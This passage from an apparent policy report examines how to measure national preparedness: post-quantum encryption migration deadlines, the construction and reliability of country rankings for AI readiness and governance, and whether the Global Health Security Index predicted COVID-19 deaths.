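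Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years migration will take, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. There will be trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose an agency's data must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes 7, and a machine that can break the current encryption is 12 years away. A message sent just before migration ends in year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but an adversary who has kept a copy can read it from year 12. Messages sent in the first two years are safe because they no longer need to be secret by the time the encryption breaks. Those sent between years 2 and 7 are exposed for part of the time they should be secret. To avoid this, the agency would have to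 finish migrating within two years.

*y* is the easiest of the three quantities to measure, and the method behind the later year 2000 grades is a good way to estimate it. If an agency has 700 vulnerable systems and migrates 100 a year, *y* is seven years, even if the agency officially plans to finish in four. Estimates of *z* are guesses about future science, so an evaluator should try several values.

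Official deadlines imply an assumption about *z*. The table assumes that each organisation finishes on time and has data that must stay secret for ten years.

| Organisations and systems | Target for finishing | Old encryption must last until |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems too old for the new algorithms | 2030 (phase-out) | 2040 |
| US War Department, high-impact systems | 2030 | 2040 |
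| US War Department, broader force | 2031 | 2041 |
| Large organisations in Britain | 2035 | 2045 |

ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives the US dates and adds that new commercial products for national security systems must support the new algorithms from 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the British date, along with an earlier target of having a migration plan by 2028. Britain's guidance covers large organisations in general, while the US dates cover some of the most sensitive systems in the country, so Britain's later date doesn't prove that it is less prepared.

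Before an agency can report a migration rate, it needs an inventory of the encryption it uses, much of which is inside products bought from companies. In November 2025, the Pentagon ordered its components to identify all the encryption they use, from weapons and cloud services to mobile phones, and to name officials to lead the migration, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Orders Rapid Shift to Post-Quantum Crypto*. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged those who run national security systems to make an inventory, and to track and report the vulnerable systems. It also warned that some hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

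Ordering an inventory shows awareness of the problem, but the number of inventoried systems that no longer depend on the old encryption is a better indicator of preparedness. By July 2024, civilian agencies had reported enough information for the White House to estimate that migrating their priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. That estimate doesn't show how much of the migration is complete.

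Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already had post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. A few popular browsers and websites can raise this share quickly, while a government's old payroll system or a satellite's firmware would barely affect it. Using it to measure government preparedness would therefore exaggerate progress.

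### A discovery that outsiders couldn't see

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This possible threat to encryption came from mathematics rather than quantum hardware. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

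They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. So for some time, at least some US officials knew of a serious technological risk that appeared in no speech, survey or public register. An evaluator using those sources to score the government's awareness at the time would have missed what these officials knew, however carefully the evaluator coded them.

Even when officials acted, outsiders could easily misread the reason. The NSA's advisory of 2 December came two days after Anthropic had published research on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, and press reports linked the advisory to that research. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies acknowledged that AI models had solved previously unresolved mathematical problems, and urged government and industry to upgrade their systems quickly. But they said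 recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography, and they didn't identify the discoveries behind the warning. The companies have since revealed that the government's announcement that day also referred to the unpublished weaknesses, which are unrelated to Anthropic's papers.

The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery along with their methods. Outsiders therefore still can't tell from the announcement how long notification took, or whether the government took days or months to issue its advisory. There is good reason for the secrecy, since details could help attackers.

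Mosca's inequality is also harder for outsiders to apply, because only people with access to the findings can judge whether the weaknesses reduce *z*. If they reduced it from 12 years to 9, the agency in the example would have 8 years of exposed messages instead of 5. An auditor with a security clearance could check the dates in confidence and publish only the intervals. Everyone else can watch whether agencies migrate faster after 2 December than before.

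## Combining indicators into country scores

An evaluator can draw dozens of numbers for each country from speeches, surveys, statutes, budgets and exercises. A composite index combines them into a single score, which makes countries easy to compare. But its builders have to make many choices, and these can move a country by 30 places in the ranking even if its government changes nothing.

### Building an index in six steps

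In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) describe how they built an index of 135 countries. The index covers how well governments protect people's rights as AI spreads, but the steps would be much the same for other subjects.

1. Choose indicators. They chose 38: 17 on government AI policy, 5 on the role of civil society, 15 on background conditions such as the rule of law, and 1 on governments' own harmful uses of AI.
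2. Put them on one scale. For background statistics, the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100. The formula is 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
3. Fill gaps. A country with a missing statistic usually gets the average of countries in the same region and income group.
4. Choose weights. Government policy counts for 60%, background conditions for 30% and civil society for 10%.
5. Combine. They average the indicators within each of five subject areas, apply the weights, and average the five results. A country whose government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy then loses 4% of its score for one documented case, rising to 10% for four or more.
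6. Test sensitivity. They recalculated the ranking in 47 versions with different scales, weights and ways of combining.

The second step can make a country's score depend on what others do. Suppose the country with the most AI testers has 200, the country with the fewest has none, and a third has 50, which gives it a score of 25. If the first country hires another 200, the third country's score falls to 12.5, even though it still has 50 testers. Adeleke and colleagues avoided this for their policy indicators by using a fixed scale of 0 to 22 points.

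Filling in missing data means guessing about countries that publish little. Palestine lacked 8 of the 15 background statistics. When the researchers replaced missing values with zeros as a test, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by ten or more places. Index builders can also leave a country out. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* reports scores for how prepared central governments are to use AI, but not for Germany or the United States, which did not take part in the survey.

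An indicator's weight can be quite different from what a reader would expect. The indicator on AI safety and security is one of four policy indicators in its subject area, so it makes up 1/4 × 60% × 1/5 = 3% of the score before any penalty. The share of a country's electricity from low-carbon sources also makes up 3%, and leaving it out changed the ranking more than leaving out any other indicator.

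How points are divided within an indicator matters as much as the indicator weights. Of the 22 points for each policy indicator, up to 12 depend on the type of document a government has issued and up to 6 on the number of projects it has carried out. A government with no projects can still earn 9 points, or 41 on a 100-point scale, for a guideline that covers every sector and theme. Giving a policy its own budget adds a quarter of a point, or about 1 on the same scale.

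The sensitivity test shows which ranks are reliable. Norway ranked first throughout its published range. The United States ranks 27th, with a range of 21st to 33rd, and China ranks 42nd, with a range of 40th to 72nd. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they cover only 15 of the 47 versions and leave out each country's highest and lowest ranks among those 15. The excluded versions include all those that use a geometric mean, which changed the ranking most.

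### What an average hides

Most indices use the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength fully offset a weakness. The geometric mean, √(*a* × *p*) for awareness *a* and preparedness *p*, penalises imbalance. A third option is to report only the lower of the two scores.

| Awareness | Preparedness | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
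| 20 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

The arithmetic mean gives all three governments the same score. The other two methods separate the balanced government from the unbalanced ones, but only the two original scores show whether a government lacks awareness or preparedness.

In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, Poland ranks 17th with a score of 33.75, and the Netherlands ranks 19th with 32.35. Poland's six category scores range from 20 to 50, while those of the Netherlands range from 8 to 70. A weighted geometric mean of the published category scores would lower Poland's score to about 32 and the Netherlands' to about 24.

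A drawback of the geometric mean is that a single zero reduces the whole score to zero. Adeleke and colleagues reduced this effect in their tests by adding 50 to each component before combining them, then subtracting 50 from the result. Two equally weighted components of 80 and 0 would then give √(130 × 50) − 50, or about 31, instead of 0. The choice of 50 is also a judgement, and a larger number would bring the result closer to the arithmetic mean of 40.

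The best way to combine indicators depends on whether one ability can replace another. Taking the lowest score suits abilities that are all indispensable, as many seem to be for containing an escaped AI model. Averaging the scores is reasonable when abilities can replace each other, as with several hospitals that can take one another's patients.

### Indices of using AI

Two of the best-known indices mainly measure how well a country can use AI and benefit from it. The first is the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assessed how far 195 governments can use AI to benefit the public, based on 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The United States came first with 88.36 out of 100, followed by France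 and the United Kingdom.

Only the resilience group is mainly about coping with harm AI might cause, and it covers social, economic and environmental disruption as well as national security. A country's overall score can be a poor guide to its resilience score. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall but scores 43 on resilience, while Kenya ranks 68th and scores 71. Kenya also scores higher on resilience than the Netherlands, which ranks 4th overall.

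A country's rank may also change because the index changed. Earlier editions measured only how ready governments were to use AI in public services. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the year the index's scope widened. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt rose 14 places. Some of these gains may reflect real progress, but the ranks alone can't show how much.

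Some of the first ranks published for 2025 were wrong. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported in December that the Philippines was 49th and Indonesia 42nd. Oxford Insights later found incorrect scores in its December report, and the corrected edition of January 2026 ranks the Philippines 43rd and Indonesia 46th.

The other index, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) AI Preparedness Index, covers 174 countries. Adeleke and colleagues say it measures preparedness for adopting AI, based on digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, economic integration and regulation. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) puts more emphasis on whether a society could absorb the disruption, for example by retraining workers. Both descriptions are about economic change, so a country could do well on everything they cover and still have nobody who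 could order a data centre to cut off an AI system.

### Indices of governing AI

The AGILE Index comes from a group led by Zeng Yi, who also led the World Internet Conference's assessment. The 2025 edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covers 40 countries with 43 indicators. These fall into four groups: how developed a country's AI is, the environment for governing it, the laws and other instruments, and their effectiveness.

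The designers believe governance should keep pace with AI development, so they measure both. A country can therefore raise its total by building more AI, even if its ability to control AI stays the same. High-income countries averaged 48 for AI development, compared with 24 for other countries. The other countries scored slightly higher on effectiveness, partly because their publics accept AI more readily. Public trust may help a government introduce AI, but it is weak evidence that anybody understands the dangers.

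China overtook the United States for first place in 2025. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to a more lenient US approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The repeal removed legal instruments, but the US centre that tests AI models kept operating, so practical capacity may have fallen less than the score. The project received funding from the Chinese state and the city of Beijing, which is a reason to check China's result but doesn't make it wrong.

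The same group's *Global Index for AI Safety* (February 2025) is more relevant to catastrophic risk. It gives each of 40 countries a score based on six groups of indicators: the safety environment, national institutions, laws and frameworks, research, international participation, and planning for existential risks. The United States scored 76.0, the United Kingdom 74.6 and China 72.7. Only 12 countries scored above 28.

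The existential risk scores measure almost nothing about governments, although this group of indicators looks like the most useful one for measuring awareness. Government planning accounts for 60% of the group's score, and the assessors marked it as absent in all 40 countries. That was a strict judgement, since Britain's first National AI Strategy had already acknowledged such a risk. The other 40% comes from the Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies, so any difference between countries' scores came from their companies. Only the United States, Britain and China had a graded company, and the best grade was Anthropic's D+.

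Other items are easier for countries to score on but may measure the wrong thing. Argentina gets credit for a national AI safety institution because of its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the government announced as one of its new tools against cybercrime. A police unit that uses AI is very different from an institute that tests whether AI models are dangerous.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) has the widest coverage of these three. It reports that 126 of the 135 governments show a commitment to responsible AI, but the average score is only about 35 out of 100. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a government had an active policy or law on one of the index's topics. They also found credible evidence that 35 governments had used AI in ways that posed unacceptable risks.

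These findings are useful for judging how far governments carry out their promises. But most of the index covers topics such as discrimination, workers' rights and access to public information, and the index doesn't measure whether any policy works. Ranking first therefore doesn't show that Norway could handle an AI emergency.

### Measuring resilience to attack and readiness for sentient AI

Gandhi and colleagues start from particular dangers rather than AI in general. Their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework divides a country's resilience into three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm. Coping capacity covers what the society can use to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers the policies that reduce or prepare for the risk over the longer term.

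| Part | Possible indicators for cyberattacks | Possible indicators for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services, past attacks | Population health and density, access to weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Incident response, how widely people install security updates | Emergency plans, trained medics, stocks of treatments |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards | Screening of synthetic DNA orders, long-term health planning |

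The same fact can raise a country's score in one index and lower it in another. Estonia scores 99.63 out of 100 for public sector adoption in the Oxford Insights index, partly because those indicators reward delivering government services online. Under the framework, heavy reliance on digital services would count as a vulnerability to cyberattacks. Both assessments can be correct, but an evaluator who averaged them would lose useful information about Estonia.

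Evaluators can score each item from official statistics, a questionnaire completed by local officials or experts, or both. They can then publish a total score or a label such as "high readiness". Gandhi and colleagues did neither in their trial on Australia, but they still identified specific gaps, including in medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and government agencies' adherence to good cybersecurity practice. A minister can learn more about what to fix from a list like this than from a score of, say, 64.

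*The Sentience Readiness Index* takes nearly the opposite approach and scores everything in points. Policy and the readiness of professions each count for 20%, and institutions, research, public discussion and adaptive capacity each count for 15%. Each category has its own scoring guide. The policy guide, for example, has four items worth up to 25 points each, including how easily legal definitions could stretch to cover AI. Language models used these guides to score every jurisdiction, and advisers and consultants then reviewed the scores and the reasons for them and corrected errors.

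In tests, most changes to the weights made little difference, but the scores themselves were less stable across repeated runs. The Netherlands scored between 30.4 and 50.3, enough to move it from "minimally prepared" to "partially prepared". For the 15 jurisdictions with at least three runs, the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, averaged 4.4 points. The United Kingdom leads the European Union by only 2.25 points, so first place could easily be due to noise. Testing the weights can't detect this problem because every test uses the same uncertain scores.

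The review of the scores is also weaker evidence than independent scoring, because reviewers who see a model's score and reasons may be swayed by them. No one formally measured agreement between independent raters. The author plans to have several people score the countries blind in the next edition.

### Seven indices compared

Countries' places differ widely between these indices. Each number below is a rank.

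| Country | Iida and colleagues, 195 countries | *Global Index for AI Safety*, 40 countries | Adeleke and colleagues, 135 countries | *The Sentience Readiness Index*, 31 jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 27 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| China | 8 | 3 | 42 | 21 |
| Norway | 10 | 28 | 1 | 12 |
| Italy | 25 | 14 | 2 | 24 |

Levy Yeyati measured this kind of disagreement by comparing five indices, from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford University, the OECD and Tortoise Media. The average correlation between pairs of indices was 0.47, where 1 means that countries' scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. Adding the AGILE Index and an earlier edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* lowered the average to 0.33. The Inter-American Development Bank published a later version of the study as *Are We Ready for AI?*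 (2026), which reports these figures as 33–47%.

When two indices have a correlation of 0.47, one accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other (0.47² = 0.22). Correlations between individual pairs varied widely. The correlation was 0.93 between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices, but 0.05 between those of Tortoise and the OECD. The responsible AI index and Stanford's measure of AI activity had a negative correlation, −0.44, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, compared with 4 for the United States.

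Low correlations don't by themselves show that an index is bad. A measure of AI research and a measure of rights protection should rank countries differently if they measure different things. Some of the variation also comes from differences in dates and countries covered. Stanford's index had only 36 countries, and correlations tend to be lower within a small group of similar countries than across the whole world.

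More worryingly, the indices differed even when they measured the same subject. Six of the seven had a measure of innovation and research, and the average correlation between these measures was only 0.58. High correlations can also be a problem. The Oxford Insights and IMF indices are meant to measure different things, so their correlation of 0.93 suggests that both mostly capture something more general, such as how well a country's institutions and digital services work. Treating them as independent evidence would count much of the same information twice.

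### Investing for the index

Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index", spending on what raises their rank instead of what their country needs. The clearest example is Saudi Arabia, whose 2024 strategy for data and AI aimed to rank the country among the top 15 in AI. Levy Yeyati also says the United Arab Emirates set up AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to climb innovation rankings, and that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no money to carry them out.

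The evidence is suggestive but limited. The Saudi goal shows that a government cared about its rank, but not that it neglected anything more important. The Emirates had good commercial reasons to recruit AI specialists regardless of the rankings, and Levy Yeyati calls the Latin American evidence anecdotal.

Researchers could test the argument by comparing indicators that an index includes with closely related ones that it leaves out. If an index starts to count national AI strategies, and the number of strategies rises while the money and staff behind them do not, governments are probably responding to the index. If all three rise together, the index may have encouraged real work, or governments may have become more interested in AI for other reasons. Comparison with countries outside the index would help separate these two explanations.

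Index builders can make gaming harder by giving more points for results than for documents and by checking governments' claims. Oxford Insights invites countries to submit evidence for the next edition of its index, which should fill some gaps in public records but also favours governments with staff to spare. Keeping the exact questions secret until the assessment is over would make it harder for governments to prepare only for those questions, although outsiders would need full access afterwards to check the scores.

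Levy Yeyati instead proposes that every country have the same basic indicators, such as digital infrastructure and skills, and choose additional ones that suit its priorities, such as innovation or social resilience. This would be fairer to countries with unusual needs. For catastrophic risks, however, it could let a government avoid the subject it handles worst, so some indicators of preparedness would have to be compulsory.

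### Why indices are still useful

Comparing countries can show a government how common a policy is elsewhere, which a study of one country cannot. Adams and colleagues asked the same questions in 135 countries and found that 53% have a policy or law on AI literacy, while only 18% require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. A government that has neither may learn that AI literacy policies are common and disclosure requirements are still uncommon. These findings do not depend on the total scores the researchers calculated.

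*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) does not rank countries, which keeps such gaps visible but attracts less publicity than a ranking would. A newspaper is more likely to report that a country has fallen ten places than that it lacks an incident-reporting law, and a minister may find the fall in rank harder to ignore.

That same pressure leads governments to invest in order to score well on the index. It does the most good when the easiest way to improve a score is to fix the problem. A government can gain points for an AI strategy by publishing one that nobody carries out, but it would have more trouble improving its median time to deliver a shutdown order in unannounced exercises without getting faster.

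## Whether preparedness scores predicted results in the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic is the largest test so far of whether national preparedness scores predict results. Researchers had scored nearly every country a few months before the outbreak, and almost all of them then faced the same virus. Early studies suggested that countries with higher scores did worse. Later studies mostly reversed that finding, but researchers still disagree about how much the scores add to predictions based on national income alone.

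### What the 2019 index measured

In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a US security think tank) and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment, which covers political, social and economic conditions that could make an outbreak worse.

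The index relies on public documents. *Governing and Measuring Health Security* (Kentikelenis and Seabrooke, 2022) describes how country teams collected laws and policies, and researchers in the United States then judged the evidence and assigned scores from a manual. Governments had little input, which kept them from inflating their scores but also made mistakes harder for them to correct.

On the Global Health Security Index, the United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, although British planners had prepared for influenza. Equatorial Guinea came last with 16.2 (Goldschmidt, 2022, *The Global Health Security Index*). The average was 40.2, and high-income countries averaged only 51.9. Early in the pandemic, President Trump cited his country's first place as a reason not to be alarmed. The index did not support that conclusion, since it showed that most countries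 were poorly prepared.

### Early results pointed the wrong way

In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020), Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues expected countries with higher scores to find their first case sooner and have fewer deaths. To test the first expectation, they counted the days from 31 December 2019 to each country's first confirmed case, stopping on 20 February 2020. Until then, every country's first case had a link to travel from China, so they could use flight data to estimate how likely each country was to import the virus.

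By that date, 26 countries outside China had reported a case. Countries in the index's top band, "most prepared", had taken a median of 26 days to detect one, compared with 30 in the middle band and 27 for the two countries in the bottom band. After the researchers excluded Nepal, an outlier, the risk of importing the virus explained 63% of the variation in detection time, and the index explained very little more.

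This was an imperfect test of detection because nobody knew when the first infected traveller had reached each country. A country that took 28 days might have found that traveller at the airport or three weeks after arrival. The 7-1-7 target avoids this problem if investigators can establish when an outbreak started, because it counts from that date.

The index had a correlation of +0.31 with death rates up to 1 July 2020, so countries with higher scores tended to have slightly higher death rates. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between countries, the index was not a significant predictor, but age was. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

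Other researchers got similar results. Goldschmidt lists six analyses from March to October 2020, all of which linked higher scores to worse results. Where the analysts calculated a correlation, it was between 0.31 and 0.41. He then followed the United Kingdom and the larger members of the European Union, 20 countries in all, for longer. In July 2020 the correlation between their scores and death rates was +0.52. By the end of the year it had disappeared, by July 2021 it was −0.55, and by the end of 2021 it was −0.71.

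Countries' results changed as the virus spread, even though their preparedness scores stayed the same. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. Several early commentators praised Vietnam as a success despite its middling score of 49.1. It mostly reported fewer than ten new cases a day until April 2021, but by September it was reporting more than 13,000.

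Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, compared deaths with recoveries during the first wave in 85 countries. In simple correlations, high preparedness scores were more closely linked to severe outcomes than any other factor they examined. When they considered all the factors together, most of this link disappeared, and an older population was the strongest predictor. Outcomes also tended to be more severe where the epidemic started earlier, perhaps because doctors had had less time to learn how to treat the disease.

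### Unreported deaths and older populations

A country that tests more people and certifies more deaths can report more COVID-19 deaths than another country even if fewer of its people die. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9%. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, which were far more vulnerable to the disease.

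These differences can reverse a comparison between countries. In a hypothetical example, Country A is well prepared but has an old population, while Country B is poorly prepared but has a young one.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True deaths per 100,000 people | 200 | 300 |
| Share of deaths reported | 75% | 9% |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 | 150 | 27 |
| Deaths per 100,000 expected from its age structure | 250 | 100 |
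| True deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Country A did more than five times worse than Country B on reported deaths, but better on true deaths, and far better once true deaths were adjusted for age.

Researchers can get around under-reporting by using excess mortality, which is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected for the period. They don't need to know who died of COVID-19. The measure also includes people who died of something else because hospitals were full.

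Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, estimated a ratio like the one in the table's last row for 183 countries:

mortality ratio = excess deaths / sum over all ages of (US COVID-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age)

A ratio above 1 means a country had more deaths than it would have had at US death rates. Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between the index and excess mortality was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After the adjustment, it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for national income.

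The 2024 study separated the effects of reporting and age. The table shows the average difference in death rate associated with a 10% higher score, 300 days into each country's epidemic. All three rows adjust for national income.

| Death rate used | Difference with a 10% higher score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 9% higher | 2% lower to 22% higher |
| Estimated total deaths | 1% lower | 11% lower to 10% higher |
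| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

Each correction moved the estimate by about 10 percentage points, and together they changed the apparent link from harmful to protective. The last result is only borderline, but the equivalent figure at 100 days was 16% lower and more clearly different from zero.

These results depend heavily on estimates of unrecorded deaths. Both studies used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that models deaths in countries with poor records. When the 2023 team used estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist instead, the overall link with preparedness disappeared. The researchers note that those two models rely more on reported deaths, which might make them worse at correcting for under-reporting. But IHME's figures for countries with few records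 also come largely from a model, whose assumptions could create or strengthen the link.

Even researchers who used IHME's figures disagreed. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) separately examined how many people caught the virus and what share of them died, in 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, income, altitude and season, it found no meaningful link between either outcome and the index.

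Both Ledesma studies also have a possible conflict of interest, because each had an author from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped produce the index. On its website, the GHS Index project reported that the 2023 result showed most countries with strong capacities had lower death rates than less prepared nations, which is a more confident claim than the three sets of death estimates support.

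### Did the index measure preparedness or wealth?

Rich countries can afford laboratories and emergency planners, but they also have healthier populations and could buy vaccines sooner. A preparedness score could therefore predict deaths well even if the preparations did nothing. Wealth is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the score and the result.

Goldschmidt found that national income per person predicted excess mortality in his 20 countries about as well as the index did, with correlations of −0.71 for income and −0.69 for the index. With so few countries, the 95% confidence interval for each figure runs from about −0.9 to −0.4, so his data can't show which predicts better.

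The most recent test is Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. They included only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so they didn't have to rely on modelled deaths. For each country, they extended the trend from 2015 to 2019 to get the number of deaths expected each year, then calculated

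excess mortality ratio = (observed deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths

Dividing by expected deaths partly allows for age, since an older population has more deaths in a normal year.

Countries with higher preparedness scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. From 2022 to 2024, the link was too weak to matter much in practice. By then, excess mortality had fallen towards zero in both rich and poorer countries, so there was little difference between countries left to predict.

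Jang and colleagues then divided the countries into advanced economies, which averaged 57.9 on the index, and emerging markets, which averaged 47.4. Within each group, the link between scores and deaths was not statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the index indicates a country's general capacity better than it predicts deaths among similar countries.

That conclusion fits the data, but the data don't show that preparations were useless. With 59 countries split into two groups, the analysis could easily miss a modest effect. Requiring complete records also excluded most poor countries, where basic laboratories might make the largest difference. The researchers used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after most of the deaths in the two years with the clearest results. This is therefore not strictly a test of a forecast, although the 2023 Ledesma study got nearly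 identical results with the 2019 edition.

Comparing how much countries changed when the pandemic began gives stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation does, because it removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as geography. *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) used this method, called difference-in-differences, with data from 191 countries, and concluded that progress in health security made health systems more resilient. This result concerns how well health systems coped, which is a different outcome from the number of deaths. The method also can't remove differences that arose during the pandemic, such as rich countries' earlier access to vaccines.

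If a preparedness index predicts results only because rich countries score well, a government could learn as much from a table of national incomes, and its health minister would have no reason to expect that raising the score will save lives.

### What the score left out

Bollyky and colleagues argue that the leading preparedness measures fail to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low but had few infections and deaths after adjustment for factors such as age and income. By contrast, the United States ranked first on the index in the 2023 Ledesma study but had only the 41st-lowest age-adjusted mortality among 57 high-income countries.

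Bollyky and colleagues found that public trust was a better predictor than preparedness. Their model implies that the world would have had about 40% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted one another at least as much as people in Denmark do, and about 13% fewer if they had trusted their governments at least as much. Both figures hold only if trust caused the lower infection rates. Countries where people trust one another also tend to have less corruption and inequality, which may explain part of the difference. The demographic, economic and environmental factors that the researchers adjusted for explained less than half of the variation in infection rates.

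The separate parts of the index show a similar pattern. These are the correlations between each part's score and age-adjusted mortality in the 2023 Ledesma study. A more negative number means a stronger link between higher scores and fewer deaths.

| Part of the index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Risk environment as a whole | −0.59 |
| Planning for emergencies | −0.27 |
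| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The items closest to the ordinary meaning of preparedness, such as exercises, were the weakest predictors of results. Exercises may still help. After adjustment for income, the estimate for them pointed towards fewer deaths, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality in places that are not islands, but had no meaningful relationship with it in islands. An island can keep a virus out by closing its borders, even if its laboratories are poor. Ledesma and colleagues attribute the low death rates of Iceland, Australia and New Zealand to strong, coordinated government responses, but all three are islands, so their isolation probably helped too.

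The main reply to these criticisms is that the index measured capacity, and no such score can predict how a government will use that capacity. Bollyky and colleagues partly agree, saying that the index was meant to identify gaps for governments and donors to fill and was never meant to predict the outcome of a pandemic. A laboratory that proved unimportant against COVID-19 could still be essential against another disease.

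This defence is reasonable for the index as a list of gaps, but not for its overall ranking. A government that cites its rank to reassure people is using it as a forecast. The index's makers have also urged the WHO, the World Bank and other funders to use the scores when choosing which countries to help. To be useful for that, the index must at least identify the gaps that matter most.

The index's makers responded to the criticism. GHS Index (2022) reports that the project's own comparison with excess mortality highlighted social and governance factors, and the 2021 edition added measures of political risk, social trust and the quality of information. These measures may improve the index's forecasts, but a low total score could now reflect either missing laboratories or public distrust. Because the makers chose these measures after seeing the results of one pandemic, only another outbreak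 can show whether they predict results.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Governments also score themselves under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that requires each of 196 countries to report every year on its ability to handle outbreaks. The WHO has no legal power to verify the answers. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, it introduced voluntary Joint External Evaluations as a check. Officials gather evidence from their own ministries, then a team of foreign experts visits for about a week, reviews the evidence and assigns scores. The government can comment on the draft but cannot change the evaluation.

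*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. The researchers, all WHO staff, found 108 cases across 93 countries in which a country had completed both assessments in the same year. They matched questions on the same subject and converted the five levels to a 100-point scale, so that one level equals 20 points.

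| Period | Paired assessments | Matched questions | Average amount by which self-scores were higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 52 | 11 | 20 points |
| 2018–2020 | 31 | 9 | 8 points |
| 2022–2023 | 22 | 28 | 6 points |

The other three pairs date from 2021 and early 2022, when the pandemic prevented most visits. The average gap therefore shrank from one level to less than a third of a level.

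Better questions probably explain much of the improvement. Until 2018, the self-assessment asked yes-or-no questions, so a government could say it had a surveillance system whether the system covered one city or the whole country. The WHO replaced the yes-or-no answers with five levels, and later editions of both tools defined the levels more clearly and shared more questions. The WHO also split some questions that combined two subjects, such as preventing hospital infections and monitoring them. Agreement on the split questions improved considerably, though a significant gap remained.

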